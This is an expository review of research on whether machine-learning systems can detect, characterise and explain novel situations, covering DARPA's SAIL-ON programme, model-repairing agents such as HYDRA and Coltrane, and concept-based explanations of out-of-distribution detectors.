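# Whether machine-learning systems can explain why a situation is novel and what adaptation it requires

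## What counts as a novel situation, and what explaining it would take

A machine-learning system works well while its surroundings match the data and assumptions used to build it. When they stop matching, the situation is novel. Many methods can flag such situations. It is much less clear whether a system can also describe what is different and what it should change, whether such a description helps it adapt, and whether its statements about its own difficulties are true. Work on robotics, planning, interpretability (the study of what happens inside trained models) and language models bears on these questions, as does work on driving and medical diagnosis, where someone has to decide what to do after a system flags a novel situation.

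Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022), in *AI Autonomy*, describe a robot that greets hotel guests. When its camera picks up John, whose face it has learned, it greets him by name. When a stranger arrives, the robot has to detect that he matches nobody it has learned, welcome him, ask his name and take some pictures. If he answers "David", the robot trains on the pictures with that name as their label, and David is no longer new to it on his next visit.

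A hotel robot that detects something unfamiliar may still be unable to classify it as a person or a dog or, if it is a person, as a guest or someone making a delivery. The robot should welcome a stranger with luggage, ignore one without luggage, since greeting him is not its job, and message the hotel staff about an animal. Liu and colleagues conclude that a system must characterise a novelty before it can respond to it. They represent the two steps as a pair (c, r), where c is the characterisation and r is the plan of action that follows from it. A system that can't characterise the novelty falls back on a low-risk default, which is to do nothing in the hotel and to slow down or stop on the road.

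That fallback qualifies their conclusion a little, because a system can respond without characterising the situation, and sometimes the response will be good enough. But such a system cannot respond differently to a dog and a guest.

### Detecting, characterising, adapting

The hotel case involves three separate abilities. Detection is judging that something is novel, without saying what. Characterisation is describing what is different in terms that the system or a person can use. Adaptation is making any change to handle the novelty.

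Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, makes nearly the same distinctions for physical machines, and his example shows why the middle ability might matter. An unmanned underwater vehicle begins to veer to the right, and a monitoring component detects that it has left its expected course. Either a cross current or a misaligned propeller could be the cause, so a diagnostic component has to generate both hypotheses, evaluate them and pick one. The vehicle needs a controller that allows for currents in the first case and a new model of the propeller in the second. Langley also argues that usually only some aspects of an environment change, and that a system that cannot tell which ones has to relearn everything, which takes more time and experience than a vehicle in trouble is likely to have.

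DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a programme built around these abilities from 2019 to 2023, called Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON). In the launch announcement, *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), programme manager Ted Senator said that a system must recognise that the world has changed, characterise how it changed, adapt its response, and then update its world model (its representation of how its environment behaves).

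*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) reviews the programme's results. It is an insiders' account, since Senator is one of the four authors and another, Bryan Loyall, is first author of a paper on one of the programme's agents. It reports that researchers had too often tested their systems on novelties they had created themselves and could therefore anticipate. SAIL-ON therefore put a firewall between the ten teams that designed agents and the six that evaluated them. The evaluators built generators of hidden changes for games such as Monopoly, Minecraft and Angry Birds, and for perceptual tasks such as image recognition.

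The programme also sorted the possible changes into a hierarchy. Langley records nine types in an early version, but the final version has eight. Of these, three concern single entities (objects, agents, actions), two concern several entities at once (relations, interactions), and three concern wider phenomena (environment, goals, events). The programme illustrated each type with chess. For example, adding extra columns to the board changes the objects, swapping the starting positions of rooks and bishops changes the relations, and requiring a player to capture one piece of each type to win changes the goals. In the last phase, the agents had to place each novelty in this hierarchy as well as cope with it.

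A category label still explains little. The label "relations" doesn't specify which pieces moved or which part of a chess program's play no longer works. Holder and colleagues want future systems to go further and "characterize why a situation is novel and what changes need to be made". They consider this especially relevant to autonomous vehicles and medical diagnosis, where they think understanding a system's decisions matters as much as accuracy.

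### A definition of novelty

DARPA's 2019 call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)*, defines novelty as situations that violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment or their interactions. The idea is sound, but it is hard to check whether a situation violates an implicit assumption, because nobody has written that assumption down. *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, a 2021 conference paper by Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues that came partly out of the same programme, offers something closer to a measurement.

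In their framework the world is at each moment in some state w. The agent has no direct access to w. It receives an observation x = P(w), where the perceptual operator P stands for the sensors and any processing between them and the agent. From x and its current internal state the agent computes a new internal state and an action. A function D, chosen for the task, measures how dissimilar two states are, and a threshold δ fixes how much dissimilarity still counts as "the same". Novelty can then arise in three places:

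- A *world novelty* is a state whose dissimilarity to every state the agent has experienced exceeds the threshold: min D_w(w′, w) > δ_w, with the minimum running over all past states w′. Only an oracle with the full record of the world could establish this.
- An *observation novelty* passes the same test with a dissimilarity D_o that compares only what reaches the agent through P.
- An *agent novelty* occurs when the agent can map x to none of its internal states, or maps it to a state reserved for novel inputs.

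Agent novelty thus depends on what the agent does with its input. If a diagnostic system classifies a disease as a known one, there is no agent novelty, no matter how new the disease is.

Dissimilarity alone does not show whether a change matters, so the framework adds regret. For an observation x and an action a, regret is R(x, a) = ℓ(x, a) − ℓ(x, a*), where ℓ is the loss and a* is the best action available on the same observation. The framework also defines a corresponding regret for the world as it really is, which again only an oracle can compute.

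Boult and colleagues try this on CartPole, a standard exercise in which a program pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The state of the world includes gravity, the masses, the length of the pole, the strength of the push and any sideways force on the cart. The agent observes four numbers: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. They measure how dissimilar two worlds are by starting both in the same observed state, applying the same push, and comparing where the cart and pole end up next. The dissimilarity is in effect the prediction error of an agent that is optimal in one world but is placed in the other. The agent does not observe gravity directly, but a change in gravity can still be an observation novelty because it changes how the pole falls.

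To address explanation, a definition of novelty has to combine dissimilarity and regret, because new wallpaper in the hotel could count as novel by dissimilarity alone, and every mistake would count by regret alone. A situation is therefore novel for a given system and task if it breaks a stated or unstated assumption on which the system's competence at that task depends. This definition is narrower than that of Boult and colleagues, who also count harmless changes as novelties and call them "managed".

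### Four hard cases

A rare event isn't novel if the system already allows for it. Feeney, Schneider and colleagues (2022) draw this distinction in *NovelCraft*, a dataset for testing novelty detection in a version of Minecraft. An outlier is a rare event that the existing model expects, whereas a novelty suggests that the model needs revision. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a chief executive's salary is far from everyone else's in the company, but nobody needs to revise a model because of it.

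A deer in a crowded city street is harder to classify, and Liu and colleagues have given two answers. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (Liu, Robertson and colleagues, 2021) holds that a thing seen before is merely surprising when it turns up in an unlikely place. The later paper calls the same kind of case "contextual novelty". Under the test of broken assumptions, the answer depends on the car. The deer breaks an assumption if the car's planner rules out deer downtown, but not if the planner assigns them a low probability and brakes for them anyway.

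Suppose the CartPole world contains a second cart and pole, which the agent does not observe and which never touch the first. A change in the second pole is a world novelty but not an observation novelty. If the task required detecting this change, the agent's score would suffer because no observation could reveal it. Boult and colleagues call this a "nuisance" novelty, their term for cases in which regret in the world and regret computed from observations disagree. No system can explain such a change, because the information is not in its input.

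Conversely, a transmission glitch can garble the image of a scene that has not changed. A detector should flag the garbled image, but a description of strange new objects in the scene would be wrong, because the change occurred in the link between the scene and the agent.

**Some changes do not affect the task.** NovelCraft adds 51 types of object to the game that neither help nor hinder the agent, which acts exactly as before. In CartPole, an agent that simulates the next step with the wrong value for gravity or pole length still balances the pole just as well, within a reasonable range. Its predictions are wrong, but apparently not in a way that changes which push is better. A sideways force does affect which way to push, and performance falls as the force grows. Once it exceeds the cart's own pushing force, the pole falls whatever the agent does.

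Liu and colleagues propose a separate module to discard irrelevant novelties, so that a self-driving car ignores unfamiliar objects in shops along the street. This is sensible, but as Boult and colleagues themselves note, a new state of the world can affect a task in ways that nobody foresaw, so a list of what matters, drawn up in advance, may be wrong in exactly the cases of interest.

The same change can break one strategy and leave another intact. If the rooks and bishops in chess swap starting positions, a program that plays its openings from a stored list of moves will have trouble from the first move, while a program that searches ahead from the current position may need no change. Holder and colleagues report that some agents in SAIL-ON stayed resilient without any means of adapting, because their approach did not depend on the details that changed.

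In this last case, "the rooks and bishops have swapped places" is a complete and correct description of the board for both chess programs, yet only one of them has a problem. Explaining why a situation is novel *for a system* therefore requires both a fact about the world and an account of which of the system's assumptions that fact has broken. A system could report the fact without knowing which assumptions it has broken.

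### Unfamiliar inputs and shifting data

Much of the research on novelty uses a narrower notion, the out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which comes from a different distribution than the training data. In Liu and colleagues' version, a detector converts the input into the system's internal representation and measures its distance from each class in the training data. The smallest distance is the novelty score, and the detector flags the input when the score reaches a threshold. Because the score is a single distance, it doesn't show in what way the input differs from the nearest class.

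Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and novel situations overlap but are not the same. A camera image containing an unfamiliar object is OOD, but it causes no problem if the object is irrelevant to the task. If chess is given a new winning condition, each position could still have come from an ordinary game, but the program's judgement of which positions are good becomes unreliable. A detector that looks only at positions would miss the change.

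Distribution shift is a change over time or place in the data that a deployed model receives. It may not show up in any single item. Suppose the hotel begins to send its guests' luggage ahead. People without luggage now walk in all day, and none of them looks odd individually, but the robot ignores them all because it relies on guests carrying bags. Liu and colleagues distinguish the arrival of a new class from shifts in the inputs (covariate shift), in the frequency of the classes (prior probability or label shift) and in the relation between inputs and classes (concept drift). That distinction depends partly on the application. A tiger is new to a system that learned the class "animal" from dogs and chickens, but whether it belongs in that class or needs its own depends on what the system is used for.

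### Four ways to adapt

"Adaptation" covers several different changes, and they need different things from an explanation.

The simplest adaptation is to act differently. A car that meets an unfamiliar object on the road can slow down or steer round it. To do this, it must detect whether the object is moving, in which direction and how fast, but it has little need to identify the object.

Replanning requires a more specific description of the novelty. The agent in NovelCraft builds a pogo stick by a plan of roughly 60 actions, including breaking trees for wood, making a tap, setting the tap against a standing tree and collecting rubber. If some trees yield no rubber, the agent has to change several steps so that it uses those trees for wood and puts the tap against others. The description has to identify which step failed to produce its result and for which trees, because "something is wrong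 with the trees" would not be enough to work out these changes.

A system can also alter its model, as the robot does when it learns David's face. In CartPole, an adaptive agent could estimate the sideways force from its observations and use the estimate in its simulations. The change is useful because it lasts, but for the same reason a wrong diagnosis distorts every later prediction. An explanation for this kind of change has to identify the faulty part of the model, usually from very little experience.

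Finally, the system can hand over to a person, as when the robot notifies the hotel staff or a car prompts its passenger. This relies least on the machine's own stock of responses, but its description of the situation must be in words that the person can act on in the time available.

A system does not always finish characterising a novel situation before it acts. Liu and colleagues describe an interactive process in which the system acts on a rough characterisation, receives feedback from the environment and revises its course of action. For example, a vehicle that pulls to one side might vary its speed to test whether the pull changes too, then use the result to describe the problem.

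### The problem of vocabulary

A system can describe a novel object only in terms it already has. Liu and colleagues reflect this in their definition of a characterisation, which describes either the object, based on the agent's existing knowledge of the world, or the agent's uncertainty about the object. A system therefore needs rich knowledge before it can characterise anything, which is awkward because novel situations are those in which its knowledge falls short.

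In their example, a self-driving car comes upon a black patch on the road, something it has never encountered, and asks the passenger what it is. The passenger answers, "That is tar." If the car has no prior information about tar, it still doesn't know what to do and has to ask that next. A name helps only if the system can connect it to something it can use, such as information about tyre grip.

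One partial answer to the problem is that old terms can be combined to describe new situations. "The rooks start where the bishops used to" uses only words that any chess program's designer already has. Langley proposes to describe environmental change in general this way, as transformations of known elements: the spatial setting, the objects in it, the processes that act on them and the constraints they obey. Boult and colleagues object that any theory that defines the worlds, the states and an enumerable set of transformations between them describes a closed world by definition, and some novelties will lie outside it. The objection seems right, but an incomplete vocabulary can still cover most of what happens. A more practical worry is what a system does when it meets something its vocabulary doesn't fit well. Liu and colleagues recommend comparison with known objects as one strategy, so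 that the system treats a thing that looks like a dog as a dog. But some known object will always be the nearest match, even when the match is poor, and the system may report "like a dog" in the same form whether the resemblance is strong or weak.

The other reply starts from the system's possible responses, which Liu and colleagues point out are finite in most applications. A car, for example, can slow down, stop or swerve. A designer can therefore equip the system to recognise the characteristics that determine which response is needed. The car then doesn't need the concept of tar, only a way to tell surfaces it should cross slowly from those it can ignore. This argument is persuasive when the system chooses among fixed actions. It is less helpful for replanning, and least helpful for changes to the model, where nobody can list the possible corrections beforehand.

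SAIL-ON's final phase did not have to settle this question because agents described each novelty using the programme's hierarchy, in a language that the agent teams and evaluators had agreed on. Only the specific changes were secret, so a correct answer showed that an agent could assign a new change to a category it had already been given.

### The case for self-explanation

Holder and colleagues propose research into systems that explain novelty, but they do not spell out an argument for it. The four premises below are a reconstruction of that argument, drawn from their remarks and those of Liu and colleagues and of Langley, none of whom states it in this form.

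1. The system can produce a correct description of what is different.
2. What is different determines what the system should change.
3. Producing the description helps the system, or a person, to make that change.
4. The description is true of the system: it reports what actually stands behind the system's difficulty and its behaviour.

The first premise depends on what the system can perceive and what its vocabulary can describe, so it can hold for one kind of change that the designers provided for and fail for another.

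The second is the idea behind the pair (c, r). The vehicle that veers to the right illustrates it best, because a new propeller model would not correct for a current. The idea is weaker when one response suits every cause, as stopping the car often does, or when a single cause allows several reasonable repairs.

The third premise is easy to confuse with the second. Even if the right change depends on what is different, a system might find that change by trial and error, or use the difference internally without describing it. Holder and colleagues say that characterisation can help in choosing an adaptation, but report that it did not significantly improve adaptation in SAIL-ON.

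The fourth concerns self-explanation in the strict sense, a system's own statement of why it is in difficulty or why it acts as it does. Researchers call such a statement faithful to the degree that it describes what actually produced the behaviour. Suppose the hotel robot ignores a man at the door, and its stated reason is that he has no luggage, but its vision system actually responded to his uniform. The man has no luggage, so the statement will seem correct to anyone who checks it against the scene. The hotel may then adjust the rule about luggage, but the robot will still ignore guests in uniform.

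## Describing a novelty as a change to the system's model of the world

The hotel robot can give a false reason because one part of it decides whom to greet and another part states why. A designer can prevent this by giving an agent a world model of explicit rules and a planner that derives every action from them. When the world changes, the agent edits the rules until they fit what it observes. The edit describes what is different, and the planner uses the same edit to find a new plan.

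The rules usually describe actions by their preconditions, which must hold before the action, and their effects, which hold after it. Researchers often write them in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). In the pogo-stick task, for example, breaking a tree might require the agent to stand beside it and yield two logs. If trees start to yield four logs, replacing "two" with "four" in the rule explains the change completely, and a planner using the new number will break fewer trees.

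The agent has to find that edit from its observations alone, while a programmer who knew what had changed could make it in seconds.

### Learning new actions in Angry Birds

In Angry Birds, the player fires birds from a slingshot at block structures to destroy the pigs among them. *Unsupervised Novelty Characterization in Physical Environments Using Qualitative Spatial Relations* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) presents a program that learns from recorded play which events can happen in the game. The program then describes a novelty as a set of events that could not happen before.

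For each pair of objects in each frame, the program records whether they are separate, touching or overlapping, and whether each is moving toward or away from the other. It also records which of eight directions the second object lies in relative to the first, whether the distance between them counts as touching, near or far, and whether each object is present. It has to use these coarse categories instead of exact positions because a bird can reach a pig along many slightly different paths, and a model built on coordinates would treat each one as a separate event.

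A transition occurs when at least one of these five descriptions changes from one frame to the next. The program then discards the identities of the particular bird and pig and keeps only their types. It links transitions that differ by a single step in a single relation, such as "near" in place of "far", and then merges groups whose members mostly agree. Each group becomes one action. Its preconditions are the most common descriptions before the change, and its effects are the most common ones after it.

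Li and colleagues illustrate this with five transitions between a bird and a pig. The objects stay separate in all five. Three other features each appear in four of the transitions: the bird begins to approach the stationary pig, the pig's direction from the bird changes from lower left to left, and the pig is about to disappear. The distance matches in only three. The program requires 70% agreement in this example, so the resulting action specifies everything except the distance, which may take any value afterwards.

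The training data came from an agent that played 170 levels ten times each, shooting at random. The researchers kept only the 6,233 transitions that involved birds. The best model contained 593 actions and covered 93.0% of the transitions in 30 unseen levels. A neural-network method covered 94.1%, but on average only 18.7% of what its actions allowed appeared in the data, compared with 95.2% for the best model. A model that permissive would be bad at noticing novelties, because it already allows much of what a novelty might bring.

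Even the best model fails to cover some ordinary transitions, so a single uncovered transition is weak evidence of novelty. A real change in the game's physics persists and produces the same uncovered transitions repeatedly. The program therefore counts repeats, and without any novelty there were always fewer than ten.

Li and colleagues then made five changes to the game. They made the red bird bouncier, increased its drag, made wooden blocks harder to destroy, rotated the view by 180 degrees, and added a bird that looked new but behaved like the red one. After five levels, played three times each, the program could already clearly detect the rotated view and the new bird. After 20 levels, it could detect everything except the extra drag reliably and without false alarms. It turned each repeated transition that its model did not cover into a new action, and these new actions were its description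 of the novelty.

To measure how distinct these descriptions were, the researchers calculated what share of the new actions for one change also appeared among those for another. The share was zero for most pairs and 2% for the bouncier bird and the tougher blocks. It was higher for the two changes to the red bird's own motion. Of the actions for the bouncier bird, 22% also appeared among those for extra drag, and 36% of the actions for extra drag appeared among those for the bouncier bird. Once the program had added the actions for the bouncier bird to its model, unseen levels with that bird no longer looked novel, as intended, but because of the overlap, levels with extra drag did not look novel either.

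Low overlap shows that the descriptions differ from one another, but not that they identify the cause. The program describes the rotated view as a collection of events that now happen in unexpected directions. A person would say that the picture is upside down, but the program's language cannot express that. The new bird differs from a red bird only in appearance, yet it also produces a whole set of new actions, because no known action mentions its type.

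An agent also could not use the model directly to plan its shots, because the model does not separate the player's actions from later events that happen without the player, such as a block falling off a damaged tower. Li and colleagues left for future work the question of whether their descriptions help an agent adapt.

### Repairing numbers in a physical model

*ExoPredicator* (2025), a paper on world models for robots, describes a related gap in standard PDDL, which covers only the agent's own actions and treats each one as instantaneous. An extension called PDDL+ adds events, such as a bird's collision with a block, and processes, such as the bird's flight. Both take effect whenever their preconditions hold. In *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023) use PDDL+ in HYDRA, a design for agents that repair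 their own models. They built agents for the pogo-stick task, for the same Angry Birds clone that Li and colleagues used, and for CartPole++, in which the agent can push the cart in four directions instead of two.

A HYDRA agent simulates its plan in its model and compares the result with what happens when it carries the plan out. If sᵢ is the observed state at step i, ŝᵢ the predicted one and n the number of steps, the mismatch is

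C = (1/n) Σ γⁱ ‖sᵢ − ŝᵢ‖

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Small errors from sensing and rounding build up during a run, and γ stops them from dominating the total by giving later steps less weight. The exact measure of distance varies with the task. In Angry Birds, for instance, the agent adds 50 points for each pig that survives in the simulation but not in the game, or the reverse, plus the difference in the greatest height that the bird reached.

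When the mismatch exceeds a threshold, the agent searches for a repair to its model. The designer has listed the quantities the agent may change and a fixed step for each. The agent tries single steps, reruns the old plan in each altered model, and adds further steps to the most promising repairs. It prefers repairs that reduce the mismatch in few steps, and stops once the mismatch falls below the threshold.

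A falling object illustrates the procedure. An object that falls from rest for a time t covers a distance of ½gt². With g = 9.8 metres per second squared, the model predicts a fall of 4.9 m in one second, but the agent observes 2.45 m. Suppose the agent can change g in steps of 0.1, as HYDRA can in Angry Birds. Raising g to 9.9 increases the predicted fall to 4.95 m and makes the mismatch worse, while lowering it to 9.7 reduces the prediction to 4.85 m and helps a little. The search continues downwards and after 49 steps reaches g = 4.9, where the prediction matches the observation.

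The planner can now use the new value. Suppose the agent must hit a target on the ground 10 m away by throwing a ball horizontally from a height of 4.9 m. Under the old model, the ball is in the air for one second, so the agent throws it at 10 m/s. With g = 4.9, the ball stays in the air for about 1.41 seconds, and the correct speed is about 7.1 m/s. The old throw would have landed about 4 m beyond the target. The agent did not need to practise the new throw, because g was already part of the calculation of the throwing speed.

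The threshold limits how exact a repair will be. If the designer tolerated an error of 0.08 m in this example, the search would stop one step early, at g = 5.0. HYDRA's results show the same effect. When Mohan and colleagues raised the force of each push in CartPole++ from 10 to 20 newtons, the agent estimated it at 20 or 21.

The main CartPole++ test made the cart ten times heavier. The planning agents' performance fell to about 40% of the maximum, and that of a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) fell to about 20%. The HYDRA agent recovered to nearly 100% in as few as six episodes, while a version of the network that kept learning needed 300 episodes to reach about 40%. One of HYDRA's printed repairs adds 9.0 to the cart's mass, which had been 1.0, and changes nothing else. A search restricted to changing one quantity found a repair in 1.34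 seconds on average, compared with 19 seconds for the general search.

These results support the claim that a good edit speeds up adaptation, but the comparison somewhat favors HYDRA. It started with equations for the cart and pole and a list of nine kinds of quantity that might be wrong, including the cart's mass, while the network had to learn everything from rewards.

Changes to gravity in CartPole++ show what the method leaves unexplained. At roughly double normal gravity, the agent played almost as well as before and did not try to repair its model, so it gave no explanation of this large change. At about eight times normal gravity, the cart became uncontrollable. The agent kept trying to repair its model, but even a perfectly accurate model would not have let it balance the pole.

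In Angry Birds, stronger gravity made the birds fall short. The agent recovered by the 28th episode, though the time it took to find a useful repair varied greatly across the five trials. In the pogo-stick task, trees yielded two, three or five times as many logs, and the agent updated the number after one episode. Its average reward rose from about 10,000 to 15,000 points because it needed fewer actions. Most of the other tests involve some kind of damage, but this one shows that a repair can also reveal an opportunity.

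HYDRA has a second way to adapt that involves no explanation. In one altered Angry Birds level, hitting the lower pig first brings down a platform whose blocks then shield the other pig. The agent moves the task at the top of its list to the bottom and tries again, without recording in its model why the new order works. It failed completely without this reordering but succeeded in roughly half its attempts with it, and the remaining failures came from the difficulty of the shot.

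### Keeping rival explanations open

A single observation often fits several possible changes to the model. *An Integrated Architecture for Online Adaptation to Novelty in Open Worlds* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with Coltrane, an agent tested on Monopoly and the pogo-stick task. When Coltrane detects that a Monopoly property costs twice as much as before, it considers whether every rent on the property has also doubled, whether the purchase price of every property of that colour has doubled, or whether nothing else has changed. It keeps all of these possibilities, each with a degree of confidence that it adjusts as the game goes on. A rent payment at the old rate, for example, would count against the first possibility.

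Coltrane generates the candidates by program synthesis, an automatic search for pieces of code that fit the data. Its knowledge of dice, for instance, has several layers: the individual rolls, the probabilities behind them, and the type of die that could have those probabilities. A roll of 8 on one die refutes the standard model immediately, but a loaded die can be detected only after many rolls. The search starts from the existing program and is biased toward small changes, on the assumption that novelties in a familiar domain are usually small. When a player lands on an unexpected square, even small changes allow so many possible board layouts that Coltrane sometimes keeps thousands of hypotheses at once.

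A planner then simulates many continuations of the game under the revised rules and chooses a promising move. Loyall and colleagues wrote the planner's rules of thumb in the same terms as the rest of the model, so the rule that favours valuable groups of properties adjusts automatically when rents change.

In their own tests, the researchers introduced 11 changes to Monopoly and compared 100 games played with Coltrane's detection off to 100 played with it on. The table shows six of the changes.

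| Change | Games until characterised | Wins, detection off | Wins, detection on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boardwalk and Park Place swapped | 2 | 45 | 40 |
| Rent on Virginia Avenue ten times higher | 2 | 45 | 48 |
| Red properties at a quarter of the price and ten times the rent | 2 | 43 | 64 |
| Boardwalk extended to ten spaces | 4 | 39 | 61 |
| One die | 100 | 52 | 59 |
| Higher repair costs on cards | Never | 45 | 38 |

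Over all 11 changes, Coltrane won 545 of 1,100 games with detection on and 484 with it off. Only the changes to the red properties and to the length of Boardwalk gave a statistically significant gain on their own. When Boardwalk and Park Place were swapped, Coltrane characterised the change perfectly after two games but won no more often. As the researchers expected, the correct description made little difference to how to play.

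Independent evaluators also tested Coltrane on changes that its builders had not seen. In Monopoly, it reported a novelty in 66% of the games that contained one. Against three opponents, it won 50% of its games before the changes and 52% after them. In the pogo-stick task, it detected the novelty in a similar share of the altered games but completed a pogo stick in only 34% of them.

The builders' pogo-stick tests suggest one reason for that. An agent that tries to explain everything unfamiliar can fail because of a change it should have ignored. When the builders changed the material of the arena's outer walls, which has no effect on the task, Coltrane detected the change every time and then scored zero. Apparently it generated so many hypotheses about the new blocks that its planner ran out of time.

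These figures date from 2022. *Coltrane* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that makes small changes to programs written in a conventional programming language. They report that it restored performance to the level before the novelty, and sometimes beyond it, in an external evaluation and in their own demonstrations.

### From numbers to rules

HYDRA's repairs adjust quantities, but some novelties change what an agent is allowed to do. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that handles such changes in Monopoly with logical rules. Before each turn, the agent compares the board it expected with the actual one. If the game refuses an action when all its known preconditions hold, or permits it when they do not, something about the action has changed. The agent adds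 what it has learned to its knowledge base and plans again.

In one example from Thai and colleagues, a player who builds on one property of a colour group must build on all the others in the same move, or the game cancels the construction. Adjusting prices or probabilities would not capture this rule, because the agent has to represent a relation between several properties. Thai and colleagues included relations among the categories that the agent looks for. They report high rates of detection and adaptation in a third-party evaluation.

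*A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, by Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, defines types of novelty by how a description of the novelty would change the plans available to the agent. A novelty is "prohibitive" if no plan the agent can currently derive will work, but adding a statement of the novelty to its knowledge would make a working plan available. A novelty is "beneficial" if the agent already has a working plan and adding the statement would make a shorter one available.

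For example, an unfamiliar trader in the pogo-stick world might be the only source of an ingredient, offer a shortcut, or be useless. The agent has to try trading with it to find out which. A description is good enough once it contains what the planner was missing, which is a more practical standard than completeness. By this standard, the agent in the altered arena did not need to describe the walls.

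Goel and colleagues also consider a driver who has to take a ferry because a bridge has closed. If a marked detour leads straight onto the ferry, a self-driving car can follow it without any concept of a ferry. If a sign only recommends the ferry, the car has to work out what a ferry is for.

### What the designer has to supply

All these agents depend on choices their designers made before the novelty arrived. Li and colleagues chose the spatial relations, Mohan and colleagues chose which quantities could be repaired, and Loyall and colleagues chose which aspects of Monopoly might vary. Goel and colleagues call the agent's means of representation a "hard limit" on the novelties it can capture, and they accept that designers must anticipate novelties to some extent by supplying the initial categories.

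The falling object shows how limiting the permitted edits can lead to a false explanation. Suppose that gravity is normal, but a steady upward force cancels half of this object's weight. It too will fall 2.45 m in the first second. If the agent may change only g, the search will again arrive at 4.9 m/s², and the mismatch will vanish. The agent will then throw every other object wrongly. A perfect fit shows only that the edit accounts for the observations so far, and a short list of permitted edits is more likely to omit the right one.

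HYDRA could run into this problem in Angry Birds, where its agent can change its model's values for gravity, the birds' launch speed and the pigs' resilience. One novelty available for that game is a storm that pushes birds off course. None of those three quantities represents wind, so the best the agent could do is imitate its effect by changing one of them. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet add or remove preconditions, effects or whole processes, and they do not guarantee that the search will find a repair or that a repair will be correct.

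Language models might widen the range of candidates. *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (2025) presents a method in which a language model proposes short programs as world models for planning with incomplete information. The method tests each program against data and revises it based on the results. In toy problems, simulated grids and two search tasks for real robots, this could work better than asking the language model to plan directly. The tests involved building a new model, and repairing one after an unexpected change may be harder because there is much less data to test the candidates against.

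The worlds in these experiments are also small. HYDRA assumes a single change that arrives between episodes and then stays. With several changes at once, the search would have to combine edits to different quantities, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Li and colleagues kept their experiment manageable by considering only events that involved birds.

Some of these systems also get help with perception. Li and colleagues took the objects and their properties directly from the game engine, and in the pogo-stick task the game gives the type of each object. HYDRA's Angry Birds agent has to classify objects from their shapes and colours, and it mistook a new orange bird for a red one. It could still play the level, but it reported no new object. If the two birds had flown differently, the agent might have repaired its model of red birds instead of reporting a new type. An edit to the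 model accurately reflects what the planner uses, because the planner runs on the model, but there is no such guarantee for the perception that supplies the model's input.

People can check a result stated in the restricted language, which partly makes up for these drawbacks. Mohan and colleagues stress that a designer can inspect a repair such as "add 9.0 to the cart's mass". Anyone with access to the cart could also weigh it. In the falling-object case, "g is now 4.9" implies that every object will fall 2.45 m in the first second, so dropping a second object would expose the mistake about the upward force. That test would not disprove a vague report that objects are behaving strangely, but the planner could not use such a report.

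HYDRA provides some evidence that such errors are discovered. After a fourfold increase in pushing force, its first repair was sometimes wrong, and observations from later episodes led it to the correct one. That worked because the correct repair was on its list of possible repairs. Had the list not included it, further observations could have shown that the agent's explanation was wrong, but the agent would have had no way to state a better one.

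## Explaining why a single input was flagged as unfamiliar

HYDRA could explain a heavier cart because its model contains a number for the cart's mass. A neural-network image classifier also contains numbers, usually millions of them, but hardly any represent something as recognisable as mass. When a detector flags an image as unfamiliar to the classifier, there is therefore no rule that could be repaired to explain why. Interpretability researchers instead try to work out afterwards what caused the flag.

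### How a detector raises a flag

The OOD detector described earlier flags an input that lies too far from every known class. In another common convention, the score S(x) is high for a familiar input x, and the detector flags x when S(x) falls below a threshold γ. The simplest detector uses the probability of the classifier's most likely class as the score. If γ is 0.6, it passes an image that the classifier labels "zebra" with probability 0.97 and flags one labeled "zebra" with probability 0.41.

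Some false alarms result from the choice of threshold. *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) sets it so that 95% of familiar images pass, so the detector will flag about 50 of every 1,000 familiar images. If ten unfamiliar images arrive among them and the detector catches all ten, about 50 of its 60 flags will be false. An explanation method has to deal with those flags too, and ideally it would help a person see that they are false.

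### Rebuilding a detector from concepts

Choi and colleagues treat the detector as a black box and ask whether a limited set of concepts is enough to reproduce its decisions. A concept here is a direction in the classifier's internal activity that corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as stripes.

The method first splits the classifier in two at one of its later layers. The first half, φ, turns the image into a grid of patches and represents each patch as a long list of numbers. The second half, h, turns these lists into class probabilities. The method then learns concept vectors c₁, …, cₘ, each of length one, with m much smaller than the number of entries in each list. The score of concept i on a patch is the inner product of φ(x) at that patch with cᵢ, which is large when φ(x) there points in the concept's direction.

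Next, a small neural network g approximates the original description using only the concept scores. The second half of the classifier and the detector both run on this approximation. If the concepts capture everything the detector uses, the detector's scores should hardly change.

To measure this, Choi and colleagues use the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen familiar image than to a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. They define the *detection completeness* of a set of concepts as

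η = (AUROC when rebuilt from concepts − 0.5) / (AUROC of the original detector − 0.5)

with the best available g in the numerator. Suppose the original detector has an AUROC of 0.95 and the rebuilt one 0.86. The completeness is then (0.86 − 0.5)/(0.95 − 0.5) = 0.36/0.45 = 0.8, so the concepts preserve 80% of the detector's advantage over guessing.

A rebuilt detector could reach the same AUROC as the original while making different mistakes, in which case it would not reliably explain why the original flagged a particular image. Training therefore also penalises the squared difference between the original and rebuilt scores on each image, and the difference between the original and rebuilt descriptions.

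A complete explanation is not necessarily readable, so a second requirement is *concept separability*. The concept scores of images the detector accepts should be far from those of images it flags. For a single concept, separability is the squared distance between the two groups' average scores, divided by the spread of scores within the groups. The detector's decisions determine the groups, even when they are wrong.

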